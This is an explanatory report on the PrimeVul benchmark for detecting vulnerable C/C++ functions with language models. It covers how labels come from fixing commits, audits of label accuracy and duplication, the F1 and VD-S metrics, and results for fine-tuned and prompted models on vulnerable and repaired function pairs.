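# PrimeVul: how well language models detect vulnerable code

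## How vulnerable code is labelled, and what audits of the labels found

PrimeVul is a dataset of functions from open-source C and C++ programs, each labelled as vulnerable or benign. Researchers use it to measure how well language models find security flaws in code. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the dataset and reported that StarCoder2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 68.26% on the older dataset BigVul after training on it, but 3.09% on PrimeVul. GPT-4 rarely distinguished a vulnerable function from its repaired version. How much these results are due to the models, rather than the data, depends on where the labels come from.

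These tests use function-level detection, in which a model reads one function without the surrounding code and answers whether it contains a security vulnerability. Training and scoring a model take thousands of labelled functions, and most of the labels come from past repairs. When developers repair a flaw, they record the change in the project's version history as a commit, which this report calls a fixing commit. A publicly reported flaw also gets an identifier, its CVE number. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) describes each CVE, often links to the repair, and assigns the flaw to a category of weakness, its CWE. For example, CWE-787 covers writing outside the bounds of a buffer.

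Precision is the share of the functions a detector flags that are actually vulnerable, and recall is the share of vulnerable functions that it flags. F1, the score quoted above, is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), and is low if either is low. The false positive rate is the share of benign functions that the detector flags. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 functions are vulnerable, and a detector flags 200 functions, 50 of them vulnerable. Its precision is 25%, its recall 50% and its F1 33%. Its false positive rate is only 1.5%, yet three-quarters of the functions it flags are benign, because benign functions far outnumber vulnerable ones.

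### Labels from fixing commits

BigVul, CVEfixes, CrossVul and DiverseVul all label functions by the same rule. They collect commits that fix vulnerabilities, DiverseVul from security issue trackers and the other three from CVE records. They then label every function a commit changed as vulnerable before the change and benign after it, and count unchanged functions as benign. The rule takes little effort to apply and yields a lot of data. *DiverseVul* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) obtained 18,945 vulnerable functions from 7,514 commits, about two and a half per commit. For Devign, a dataset that many papers use through Microsoft's benchmark collection CodeXGLUE, three security researchers spent about 600 hours deciding which commits were security fixes, but the dataset still labels every function changed in those commits as vulnerable.

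Developers often edit sound code in the same commit as a fix, but this way of labelling assumes that a fixing commit touches only faulty code. If a fix adds a parameter to a function, they must edit every caller. They also tidy spacing and move code around. Chen and colleagues found that two of the 50 DiverseVul functions they checked were labelled vulnerable only because of a change in whitespace. Some labels come from commits that are not fixes at all. The browser project Chromium supplies 36% of BigVul's vulnerable functions. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) found that BigVul had linked most of the Chromium reports to the wrong commits, because the project's main repository is not on GitHub.

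Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, examined in detail one commit to zstd, Facebook's compression library. The commit is the listed fix for CVE-2019-11922, a flaw that let an attacker write past the end of an output buffer. It changes four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable, but only the change to `ZSTD_buildCTable` alters what the program does. The changes to the other three add debugging messages.

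Until the commit, `ZSTD_buildCTable` could write a byte to the output buffer before checking that any room remained. Zhang and Chen had an AI agent rebuild that version of the library and look for an input that reached the faulty line with the buffer already full. The first attempt crashed in the agent's own test program, not in zstd. With a later input, whose 40 records were built to make the compressor choose the faulty branch, a memory checker reported a one-byte write just past a 192-byte buffer. Given the same input, the repaired library returned an ordinary error code for a buffer that is too small. The agent also ran the changed lines of the other three functions, before and after the repair, and found no fault. One of those functions appears in the crash report only because it calls the faulty function.

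So three of the four labels are wrong, and a detector that correctly labels those three functions as not vulnerable loses points. The category is also wrong, because the flaw's CWE is for race conditions, while the fault the agent triggered is a missing size check.

### What people found when they read the functions

Ding and colleagues drew 50 functions labelled vulnerable from each of several datasets to see how common such errors are. Three of the authors, one of them a senior security expert, read each function before and after the commit, along with the commit message, the CVE, the NVD description and any developer discussion. They settled each case by majority vote, except in SVEN, a small dataset whose creators had checked the labels by hand. They counted a label as correct only if the function contained the vulnerability by itself.

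For BigVul, DiverseVul, CVEfixes and CrossVul, the PrimeVul paper reuses figures from Chen and colleagues, who had applied the same criteria, and adds no new reading of functions. Chen and colleagues read 50 functions from DiverseVul, but only 50 from BigVul, CVEfixes and CrossVul combined. The published percentages are consistent with about 32 functions from BigVul, 29 from CVEfixes and 23 from CrossVul, with some functions in more than one dataset. The intervals below are calculated from these sample sizes.

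| Dataset | Labels correct | 95% interval | Functions read | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign/CodeXGLUE | 24% | 14–37% | 50 | Ding and colleagues |
| SVEN | 94% | 84–98% | 50 | Ding and colleagues |
| PrimeVul, OneFunc rule | 86% | 74–93% | 50 | Ding and colleagues |
| PrimeVul, NVDCheck rule | 92% | 81–97% | 50 | Ding and colleagues |
| BigVul | 25% | 13–42% | about 32 | Chen and colleagues |
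| CVEfixes | 51.7% | 34–69% | about 29 | Chen and colleagues |
| CrossVul | 47.8% | 29–67% | about 23 | Chen and colleagues |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 46–72% | 50 | Chen and colleagues |

The gap between Devign and SVEN is too large to be explained by sampling error. The claim that PrimeVul's automatic labels are as accurate as hand-checked ones has weaker support. The samples are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with PrimeVul's labels being less accurate by ten points or more, and the people who judged the labels had also designed the rules that produced them.

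Croft and colleagues had earlier rated Devign's labels much higher. Two of them read 70 functions per dataset and judged 80% of Devign's labels correct, compared with 54.3% of BigVul's. The two groups' results differ partly because they defined a correct label differently. Croft and colleagues asked whether the changed code was relevant to the reported flaw, and they tentatively accepted doubtful cases, such as a function that merely calls a vulnerable one. Ding and colleagues reject such callers, as well as functions that contain one part of a flaw spread across several functions, as race conditions often are.

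Differing definitions cannot explain all of the gap between Ding and colleagues' 24% label accuracy for Devign and Croft and colleagues' 80%. Ding and colleagues put none of their Devign sample in the category for callers and other matching edits, and 18% in the one for flaws spread over several functions. Counting those as correct labels would raise Devign's accuracy only to 42%. The remaining 58% were changes unrelated to security, many from commits with messages such as "remove ad-hoc leak checking code". Croft and colleagues' breakdown of their errors implies that they attributed only about 11 of their 70 functions, or 16%, to irrelevant changes or misidentified fixes. The teams therefore also disagree about how many of Devign's commits were security fixes. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) reported figures in between: 47% of 100 Devign functions and 39% of 100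 BigVul functions were vulnerable. By any of these counts, about half or more of BigVul's vulnerable labels are wrong.

### Copies between training and test data

Scores also rise when functions in the test set have copies in the training set, because a model can memorize their labels. Ding and colleagues compared each vulnerable test function with all the training functions, ignoring differences in formatting. They found exact copies for 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul, 18.9% in CVEfixes, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in Devign. DiverseVul had already been deduplicated, but only by comparing raw text, which missed copies that differed by as little as one space.

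Random splitting causes a subtler leak. Developers often repair the same mistake in several functions with one commit, and a random split spreads those functions across the training and test sets. It can also put the repaired version of a function in the training set and the older, vulnerable version in the test set.

How much harm the copies do depends on the task. Croft and colleagues trained a detector, LineVul, on BigVul with and without near-copies of the test functions, and its overall score barely changed (0.830 against 0.829 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where the maximum is 1). On Devign, removing the near-copies lowered the score by 13.9%. In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) studied models that write repairs, using a dataset that merges BigVul with CVEfixes. The accuracy of the best-known model, VulRepair, fell from a reported 44% to 9% when they removed the copies from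 the training set, and to 13% when they removed them from the test set. Repair models may lose so much more because they can reproduce a stored fix word for word if they have seen the function before. For detection on BigVul, wrong labels seem to be a more serious problem than copies.

### How Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues first merged the commits and changed functions of BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul. They left out Devign because many of its commits had nothing to do with security. They stripped spaces, tabs and line breaks from every function, then computed a hash, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical texts. If a function had the same hash before and after a commit, only its formatting had changed, and they discarded it. If two functions in the collection shared a hash, they kept one.

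Two rules then decide which functions count as vulnerable:

- **OneFunc** accepts a function if it is the only one that the fixing commit changed.
- **NVDCheck** accepts a function if the NVD's description of the flaw mentions it by name, or if the description mentions its file and the commit changed no other function in that file.

PrimeVul drops any commit in which no function passes either rule. OneFunc would reject the zstd commit, since it changes four functions. These strict rules leave PrimeVul with 6,968 vulnerable functions from 6,827 commits, or about one per commit, compared with two and a half in DiverseVul. They also bias the dataset towards flaws with small, local repairs, because a flaw whose repair changed several functions is included only if the NVD entry points to the right place.

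The 228,800 benign functions are the repaired versions and all the unchanged functions from the same commits. Vulnerable functions make up 3% of the dataset, which covers 755 projects and 140 CWEs. Ding and colleagues sorted the data by commit date and used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for validation and the newest 10% for testing, keeping all functions from one commit in the same set. The test set holds 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 benign ones. A model trained on this split is tested only on code changes made after those in its training set, although a general model such as GPT-4 may already have been trained on the same code from other sources.

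PrimeVul also matches each vulnerable function with its repaired version and keeps only the pairs in which the two versions share at least 80% of their text. This leaves 5,480 pairs, 564 of them in the test set. These pairs are a harder test than a random mixture of functions because the two versions have nearly the same topic, length and coding style.

Later papers mostly report results on 435 test pairs instead. One of them, *ObliVul*, a detection paper from October 2026, lists 3,789 training, 480 validation and 435 test pairs in the public release.

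Version 0.1 of the dataset, released in September 2024, has fewer vulnerable functions than the paper reports. *PrimeVul Embeddings for PU Learning*, a public copy of that version, lists 4,862, 593 and 549 in the three splits, for a total of 6,004, compared with 6,968 in the paper. According to the release notes in DLVulDet's *PrimeVul* (2024), the project's code repository, version 0.1 added the commit address, the CVE description and the surrounding file for each flaw, and kept only the vulnerabilities for which the team could retrieve such details. Some of the source datasets had never recorded them.

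Scores on 435 pairs and on 564 pairs are therefore results on different tests, and small differences between them mean little. Much of the smaller set also comes from three projects. *SBVUL* (2026) retrieved the source code for 414 of the 435 pairs, and 43% of those 414 came from TensorFlow, the Linux kernel and the text editor Vim.

### An audit that ran the code

Estimates from reading only 50 functions have wide margins of error, and readers disagree about the labels. In October 2026 Zhang and Chen published an audit in which an agent, Claude Opus 5.0 working through Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, tried to trigger every labelled flaw by running the program. For each function, the agent rebuilt the program as it stood before the fixing commit, studied the patch and the CVE entry, and wrote inputs meant to trigger the flaw, revising them after each failed run. When an input worked,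 the agent replayed it on the repaired version.

The agent confirmed a label only if the evidence tied the fault to the labelled function. To reject a label, it had to show that the disputed line had run under a suitable attack and explain from the source code why the function was not at fault. A failed attack alone was not enough. Cases that met neither standard stayed undecided.

| Outcome | PrimeVul | BigVul | DiverseVul |
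|---|---|---|---|
| Functions audited | 6,004 | 10,900 | 18,945 |
| Label confirmed | 92.22% | 40.48% | 55.74% |
| Label rejected | 1.45% | 43.39% | 10.57% |
| Attack run, undecided | 6.23% | 13.58% | 32.34% |
| No usable run | 0.10% | 2.55% | 1.35% |

The figures are close to the earlier hand counts for BigVul and DiverseVul. They also support PrimeVul's labelling rules on about 6,000 functions, compared with the 100 that Ding and colleagues read. Zhang and Chen also reviewed some of the cases themselves without seeing the agent's decisions. They agreed with 91 of 100 PrimeVul confirmations and 75 of 81 rejections. If the 91% holds for all the confirmations, about 84% of PrimeVul's vulnerable labels have evidence that a reviewer would accept. The same calculation gives 37% for BigVul.

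When Zhang and Chen scored LineVul against corrected BigVul labels, without retraining it, its F1 dropped from 0.86 to 0.59, mostly because its precision fell from 0.91 to 0.47. They also left the undecided functions out of the test, so the labels were not the only change. Bad labels thus account for part of the high scores on BigVul, but an F1 of 0.59 is still far above 3%.

The agent had the patch in front of it and knew where to look, so the 92.22% does not measure how well an agent detects flaws. It could also confirm a label because of any real defect in the function, even one other than the flaw in the CVE, which is a looser standard than the human readers used. Risse, Liu and Böhme disagreed with the agent on 21 BigVul functions, and 17 of these were functions they had called secure and the agent confirmed as vulnerable. For seven of the 17, they traced the reported flaw to another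 function in the same commit, and for the other ten they did not think the commit was a security fix. No such outside comparison exists for PrimeVul.

The method can confirm that a function is vulnerable even if the repaired version shows the same fault, so confirmation does not guarantee that the repaired function in a test pair is free of vulnerabilities.

The benign labels have had no comparable audit. A benign label means only that nobody had reported a flaw in the function when the dataset was collected. Croft and colleagues found functions in BigVul that are labelled benign at first and vulnerable later, after someone reported the flaw. In an earlier dataset of theirs, there were at least twice as many such latent flaws as known ones. Zhang and Chen found that, across the three datasets they audited, 10.49% of the distinct function texts labelled vulnerable are also labelled benign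 somewhere. If a model flags an unreported flaw in one of PrimeVul's 228,800 benign functions, the detection counts as a false alarm.

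## What the PrimeVul paper's experiments measured

In experiments published in March 2024, Ding and colleagues trained five open code language models to detect vulnerabilities and prompted two commercial models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The GPT-4 version was a preview from January 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

The PrimeVul paper fine-tuned open models to detect vulnerable code. It added a classifying layer to each pretrained network and trained the whole network on labelled functions. The resulting detector reads a function and outputs a probability that it is vulnerable, without writing out any reasoning. The commands that DLVulDet published with the code limit each input to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the detector reads only the beginning of a long function.

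### Why accuracy and F1 can mislead

Only 2.7% of the functions in PrimeVul's test set are vulnerable, so a program that never flagged anything would have an accuracy (the share of all answers that are right) of 97.3%. The open models were all less accurate than that, scoring between 96.65% and 97.27%.

F1 doesn't count benign functions that a detector correctly leaves unflagged, and a detector that flags nothing scores zero. Ding and colleagues still distrust F1 because it combines missed vulnerabilities and false alarms into one number. Most code is benign, so even a detector that rarely errs on benign functions can raise so many false alarms that developers may overlook real vulnerabilities.

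The paper proposes an alternative metric, the Vulnerability Detection Score (VD-S), which is the percentage of vulnerable functions that a detector misses when it may flag at most 0.5% of the benign ones. To compute it, one lowers the probability threshold for flagging a function until false alarms reach that limit, then counts the vulnerable functions still below the threshold. Lower scores are better. A perfect detector scores 0, and one that assigns random probabilities scores about 99.5.

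Two models with almost the same F1 can have very different VD-S. On BigVul, CodeT5 and UniXcoder have F1 scores of 64.93% and 65.46%, but their VD-S is 77.30 and 62.30. At the same limit on false alarms, UniXcoder finds 38% of the vulnerable functions and CodeT5 finds 23%.

Ding and colleagues chose the 0.5% limit, which is fairly generous for large projects. In *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*, Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) counted 153,057 functions in the browser Chromium, where the limit would allow about 750 false alarms. Ding and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold at other limits, but they report results only for this one. Their scoring script also uses the test set to find the threshold. A developer has to choose a threshold before knowing the answers, and would probably do a little worse.

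### Five open models in three settings

The five open models range from 60 million to 7 billion parameters. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned each model on BigVul and tested it on both BigVul and PrimeVul. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of each model on PrimeVul and tested it on that dataset.

| Model | Parameters | F1: BigVul training, BigVul test | F1: BigVul training, PrimeVul test | F1: PrimeVul training, PrimeVul test | VD-S: PrimeVul training, PrimeVul test |
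|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 60 million | 64.93% | 5.82% | 19.7% | 89.93 |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 62.88% | 4.49% | 20.86% | 88.78 |
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 65.46% | 1.94% | 21.43% | 89.21 |
| StarCoder2 | 7 billion | 68.26% | 3.09% | 18.05% | 89.64 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 7 billion | 67.30% | 1.91% | 19.61% | 91.51 |

The paper's best-known result is StarCoder2's fall from 68.26% on BigVul to 3.09% on PrimeVul. The model was trained on BigVul in both cases, so the fall reflects the difference between its training and test data as well as anything that makes PrimeVul harder. In the third setting, StarCoder2 was trained and tested on PrimeVul and scored 18.05%. Comparing this score with 68.26% is fairer, and the fall is still large.

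The paper does not report how many functions StarCoder2 flagged, but the number can be calculated from the model's accuracy and F1. After training on BigVul, it flagged about 82 of the 25,911 test functions in PrimeVul, and 12 of the 82 were vulnerable. The 3.09% F1 therefore comes from a model that flagged almost no functions. After training on PrimeVul, it flagged about 247 functions, 85 of them vulnerable.

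The 7-billion-parameter models did no better on PrimeVul than the small ones. StarCoder2, one of the large models, had the best F1 of the five models on BigVul but the worst after PrimeVul training. This is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because Ding and colleagues trained the small models for ten passes over the data and the large ones for four.

StarCoder2's VD-S of 89.64 means that it misses about nine in ten of the 695 vulnerable functions in the test set and finds about 72. The score's limit on false positives allows about 126 false alarms among the 25,216 benign functions. These counts are calculated from the published score and the size of the test set. A developer who checked all 198 alarms would find a real flaw in a little over a third of them. Random scoring with the same number of false alarms would find only three or four flaws, about a twentieth as many as StarCoder2.

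### How much of the fall is due to rarity

Vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul than in BigVul, which lowers F1 even if a detector works equally well on both. Chen and colleagues count 11,823 vulnerable functions among BigVul's 264,919, or 4.5%. The share in PrimeVul's test set is 2.7%.

A detector's F1 falls when a smaller share of functions is vulnerable, even if its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. Suppose a detector finds 60% of vulnerable functions and flags 1% of benign ones. If 450 of 10,000 functions are vulnerable, it finds 270 of them and raises about 96 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.66. If only 270 are vulnerable, it finds 162 and raises about 97 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.61.

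StarCoder2 raised more false alarms than this on BigVul, so the lower share of vulnerable functions in PrimeVul would reduce its F1 more. *Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability* (2024) describes a smaller version of BigVul, used in many papers, in which 10,900 of 188,636 functions (5.8%) are vulnerable. If the BigVul test set had that share, StarCoder2's accuracy and F1 imply that it found about 71% of the vulnerable functions and flagged about 2.2% of the benign ones. At the same rates, its F1 on PrimeVul would be 0.56, so the lower share alone explains only a minor part of the fall to 0.18.

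But vulnerable functions are far rarer in whole programs than in either dataset. Chakraborty and colleagues tested detectors on every function in ten projects, where about 0.12% of the test functions had a known vulnerability. The made-up detector would have an F1 of 0.12 there. LineVul, which is built on CodeBERT, fell from 90% F1 on BigVul to 2% on the whole projects. Its recall rose from 84% to 90%, but its precision fell from 96% to 1% because it raised 114,629 false alarms.

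LineVul failed in the opposite way from StarCoder2, which missed nearly everything after the same kind of move. But LineVul's high recall may be misleading, because its training data probably included many of the test functions. Chakraborty and colleagues had trained it on a random 80% of BigVul and took their vulnerable test functions from BigVul too. When they instead trained it on older versions of the ten projects, with the natural shortage of vulnerable examples, its recall was 0%.

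### Attempts to train a better detector

Because so few of PrimeVul's functions are vulnerable, a detector can keep its errors low during training by rarely flagging anything. Ding and colleagues tried to correct for this with class weights. They retrained UniXcoder four times, making mistakes on vulnerable functions count 5, 20, 30 or 40 times as much as mistakes on benign ones.

With weights, UniXcoder's F1 rose from 21.43% to between 24.26% and 26.28%, but its VD-S stayed between 88.49 and 90.65, compared with 89.21 without them. These differences in VD-S are too small to be meaningful, because the test has only 695 vulnerable functions and sampling error is about two points in either direction. The weights made UniXcoder flag more functions, including more repaired ones, but did not make it better at ranking vulnerable functions above benign ones.

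The second attempt, contrastive learning, trains the network to move its internal representation of each function towards a slightly altered copy of that representation and away from those of other functions. This barely changed the results, perhaps because it also pushed apart functions with the same label. Ding and colleagues then changed the training to push apart only functions with different labels. F1 rose to 24.46%, but VD-S was slightly worse than before, at 90.50.

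The experiment tested two techniques on one model, UniXcoder, which has 125 million parameters. The results show that neither technique made UniXcoder an effective detector, and that a higher F1 does not necessarily mean a more useful detector. They are too narrow to support the PrimeVul paper's conclusion that code language models are inherently unable to detect vulnerabilities.

### Results on pairs

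The experiments so far mix functions from many projects. A detector could do fairly well on such a mixture by learning which kinds of code tend to have flaws, such as long functions that parse files. PrimeVul's pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions remove most of these clues. A model judges the two versions separately, and there are four possible outcomes:

- **Correct (P-C):** it flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one.
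- **Both flagged (P-V):** it calls both versions vulnerable.
- **Both cleared (P-B):** it calls both versions benign.
- **Reversed (P-R):** it clears the vulnerable version and flags the repaired one.

To save money, Ding and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only on the 564 test pairs. They did not measure F1 or VD-S for either model on the full test set, so these experiments do not show how well GPT-4 would pick out vulnerable functions from ordinary code.

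The PrimeVul paper used two kinds of prompt. In one, the model saw a benign and a vulnerable example and could answer only yes or no. In the other, it had to reason step by step before answering, and the published settings limit the output to 1,024 tokens. The paper also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on PrimeVul's vulnerable training functions and three times as many benign ones. The last column of the table shows correct pairs minus reversed pairs.

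| Model and method | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, fine-tuned on PrimeVul | 2.30% | 8.16% | 88.30% | 1.24% | 1.06 |
| GPT-3.5, two examples | 5.67% | 13.83% | 77.84% | 2.66% | 3.01 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 6.21% | 4.79% | 83.51% | 5.50% | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 1.24% | 5.32% | 90.96% | 2.48% | −1.24 |
| GPT-4, two examples | 5.14% | 71.63% | 21.45% | 1.77% | 3.37 |
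| GPT-4, step by step | 12.94% | 54.26% | 24.47% | 8.33% | 4.61 |
| Random guessing | 22.70% | 26.24% | 26.42% | 24.65% | −1.95 |

All the models usually gave both versions the same answer. GPT-3.5 and StarCoder2 mostly labeled both safe, while GPT-4 mostly labeled both vulnerable. The 512-token limit may partly explain StarCoder2's matching answers, since the model receives identical input for both versions if the repair comes after the cut-off.

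StarCoder2 did better on pairs from BigVul. After training on that dataset, it labeled both functions correctly in 35.23% of pairs and reversed both labels in only 2.18%. BigVul has many wrong labels and was split randomly, so recognizing flaws probably doesn't explain all of this success.

GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning got 12.94% of pairs right, well below the 22.70% for random guessing, and Ding and colleagues conclude that it did no better than chance. But this measure favors random guessing, which gives the two versions in a pair different answers half the time. On average, it gets both answers right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in another 25%. GPT-4 gave different answers on only 21% of pairs, so it could not have matched random guessing even if all of those answers had been right.

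The net score removes this advantage. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, recommend reporting it because its expected value is zero for any program that flags functions at a fixed rate, whatever their content. It equals the share of vulnerable versions flagged minus the share of repaired versions flagged. GPT-4 flagged 67.2% of the vulnerable versions and 62.6% of the repaired ones, so its net score was 4.6 points. With 564 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 8.4 points, so GPT-4 probably responded to some of the repairs, but far too few to be useful.

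Step-by-step reasoning also helped GPT-4 less than it appears from the share of correct pairs alone. That share rose from 5.14% (29 pairs) to 12.94% (73 pairs), which Ding and colleagues call slight but encouraging progress. But reversed pairs also rose, from 10 to 47. With reasoning, GPT-4 gave different answers for the two functions in 81 more pairs, split almost evenly between 44 more correct pairs and 37 more reversed ones. The net score rose from 3.37 to 4.61, a gain too small to distinguish from noise.

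### What the comparison with BigVul cannot separate

BigVul and PrimeVul differ in label accuracy, duplication, training data and whether the data is split by date. PrimeVul has 5,574 vulnerable training functions, while an 80% training split of the smaller BigVul version would have about 8,700. Ding and colleagues did not vary these differences one at a time. For example, they did not report results for a random split of PrimeVul or test PrimeVul-trained detectors on BigVul. Their experiments show that BigVul scores do not carry over to PrimeVul, but not how much each difference contributes.

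Other researchers have changed one factor at a time, and their results suggest that both labels and splits matter. In *VulValidate*, the audit that ran the code, correcting BigVul's test labels lowered the F1 of all five detectors by 0.04 to 0.27. Croft and colleagues removed near-copies from BigVul, which made almost no difference.

How the data is split into training and test sets can matter even more than the labels. When Chen and colleagues tested detectors on projects absent from the training data, F1 fell in one case from 49% to 9.4%. *JavaVulBench* (2026) reports a smaller fall on Java code, from 44.6% to 29.8% for UniXcoder. In the same tests, CodeBERT flagged no vulnerable functions on unseen projects or on later code, much like StarCoder2 on PrimeVul. But PrimeVul splits its data by date, and the same project can appear in both the training and test sets, so the results for unseen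 projects do not measure the effect of its split.

Ding and colleagues also question the task itself. Whether a function is vulnerable often depends on code elsewhere in the program, for example on whether a caller has already checked the input or how other functions use the output. They write that judging a function alone may therefore be "asking an impossible question" and would be difficult even for a person. The people who checked PrimeVul's labels had the commit and the CVE entry, while the models were given only the function. Ding and colleagues did not test how many pairs an expert could judge correctly from the same text, so it is unclear how much better than 12.94% any model could have done.

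## Newer models tested on single functions

The best score a model could get on PrimeVul's pairs depends on how often the text of one function is enough to show whether it is vulnerable. Risse, Liu and Böhme studied this in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, where they audited the labels of 100 functions marked vulnerable from each of BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Of these functions, 151 really were vulnerable. Two security researchers concluded that all 151 vulnerabilities were context-dependent, meaning that nobody could confirm them without other code or facts.

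One example comes from TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library. The function `ResizeOutputTensors` splits an array into equal parts by dividing the array's size by the argument `num_splits`. If that argument is zero, the program crashes. There is no vulnerability if every caller checks the value first, but the function's own code does not show whether they do. About nine in ten of the 151 flaws depended on the arguments a caller passes or on the behaviour of another function.

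Benign functions are just as hard to judge in isolation. The researchers examined 90 and, for 82 of them, could imagine a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable. A detector that flags every missing check would catch the TensorFlow flaw but also flag many functions whose callers do the checking.

This standard is strict because it requires certainty. An unchecked division is more suspicious than a checked one, and a detector can use that evidence without knowing the callers. Risse, Liu and Böhme did not sample PrimeVul, but many of its flaws are probably context-dependent too. Its labelling rules favour flaws with small, local repairs, but recognising such a flaw can still require code outside the function.

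If the functions contain so little of the necessary information, something else must explain the high scores on older datasets. Risse, Liu and Böhme trained a simple classifier only on how often each word occurs in a function. It reached an F1 of 86% on BigVul (compared with 96% for the best published detector), 62% on Devign (compared with 68%) and 11% on DiverseVul (compared with 48%). Superficial clues are therefore enough to achieve most of the published score on BigVul and Devign, although the experiment does not prove that the published detectors relied on them.

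### Seven newer models on PrimeVul's pairs

In September 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk of Striga (Cichoń is also at the University of Lodz) published a test of seven newer models on 200 of PrimeVul's 435 test pairs. Each model read one function at a time and answered with a verdict on the first line, followed by a brief justification. The researchers ran this test three times per function and took the majority verdict. The flag rates in the last column are calculated from the published F1 and net scores.

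| Model | Correct | Reversed | Net score | F1 | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 18% | 4% | 14 | 61% | about 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 4% | 14 | 63% | about 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 11% | 6 | 53% | about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% | 4% | 5 | 60% | about 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 1% | 7 | 66% | about 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 10% | −3 | 53% | about 60% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 7% | 1% | 5 | 43% | about 33% |

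(Cichoń and Dmitruk rounded each column separately, so some net scores differ by a point from the two columns before them.)

Newer models still score low on pairs. GPT-4 got 12.94% of pairs right in 2024, and two much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, got 9% and 8%. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, got about twice as many pairs right as either, but it also reversed 11% of pairs, so its net score is about the same as theirs. With 200 pairs, the margin of error on each pair-correct figure is about plus or minus five points, so most of the ranking is noise.

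Newer models nevertheless show signs of progress. GPT-4 gave the two versions different answers in 120 pairs and correctly identified the vulnerable version in 61% of those. Cichoń and Dmitruk also ran their models on 1,000 pairs from several sources, 423 of them from PrimeVul. Opus 4.8 got 177 pairs right and reversed 19, so it was right in 90% of the pairs where its answers differed. GPT-5.2 was right in 85% of such pairs. The comparison with GPT-4 is rough because the prompts and most of the pairs were different, but the newer models seem fairly reliable on the few repairs that change their answer.

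PrimeVul's published settings limited models to 1,024 tokens of output, while Cichoń and Dmitruk allowed 32,768. Under the lower limit, GPT-5.2 ran out of tokens before giving a verdict in 19.3% of its attempts. But on the 90 pairs tested under both limits, its pair-correct score rose only from 6.7% to 8.9% with the higher limit, a difference within the margin of error. The prompt may matter more than the output limit. Cichoń and Dmitruk used only one prompt, which asks for the verdict first, so a model without a separate reasoning phase has to decide before analysing the code.

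Training on security material did not help either. Cichoń and Dmitruk ran 61 open models on the same 1,000 pairs, and the seven tuned for security work had net scores between −3 and 4. The best of the 61, a version of Qwen3.6-27B, scored 22, the same as Grok 4.3. These results do not cover the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI have released since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2.

### Why F1 follows the flag rate

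GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 in the table and one of the lowest pair-correct scores. Cichoń and Dmitruk explain such results with a null model, an imaginary detector that ignores the code. It flags every function with the same probability *p* and judges the two versions in a pair independently. The chances of the four outcomes are then:

- both flagged: *p*²
- both cleared: (1 − *p*)²
- correct: *p*(1 − *p*)
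- reversed: (1 − *p*)*p*

Correct and reversed pairs are equally likely, so the net score averages zero. Pair-correct is highest when *p* is 0.5, where it is 25%, the same as random guessing. Of the 68 models Cichoń and Dmitruk tested, 65 scored lower than that. Pair-correct falls to 11% when *p* is 0.87.

Among *N* pairs, this imaginary detector flags *pN* vulnerable functions and *pN* repaired ones, and it misses (1 − *p*)*N* vulnerable ones, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + 2*p*). This rises with *p*, up to 67% for a detector that flags everything. The formula gives 40% at Qwen3-Coder's flag rate and about 63% at GPT-5.2's. The models actually scored 43% and 66%, so reading the code added about three points of F1 for each.

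The same pattern holds across all combinations of the study's seven models and six sets of pairs. Rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the results in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It is 0.86 between F1 and the share of pairs where the model flags both versions, but only 0.16 between F1 and pair-correct, with an interval that includes zero.

Unlike the imaginary detector, 64 of the 68 models gave the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function the same answer more often than independent judgements would. Their verdicts therefore depend mostly on the text that both versions share, and the repair seldom changes them. For 37 of the 68, the net score was indistinguishable from zero.

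F1 scores on PrimeVul's pairs can't be compared with scores on its full test set because, as in the comparison with BigVul, F1 falls when vulnerable functions are rarer. Flagging every function as vulnerable gives an F1 of 67% on the pairs, where half the functions are vulnerable, but only 5% on the full set. GPT-5.2's 66% on pairs therefore doesn't show that it did better than Ding and colleagues' fine-tuned models, which scored 18% to 21% on the full set.

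In *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal*, Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues (2026) reran several published detectors that look up related examples or descriptions of weaknesses before they answer. One of them, Llama-VD, shows Llama 3.1 8B the six most similar labelled functions from the training data. They confirmed its published F1 of 66% on PrimeVul, about three times the highest F1 in the PrimeVul paper. But the precision, recall and accuracy they report (68%, 64% and 67%) are possible together only if about half of the test functions were vulnerable. These figures also imply that the detector flagged about 30% of the benign functions. With the same recall and false positive rate, its F1 on the full test set would be about 10%. On PrimeVul's pairs, the same method with the same model had an F1 of 49% and got 12% of pairs right.

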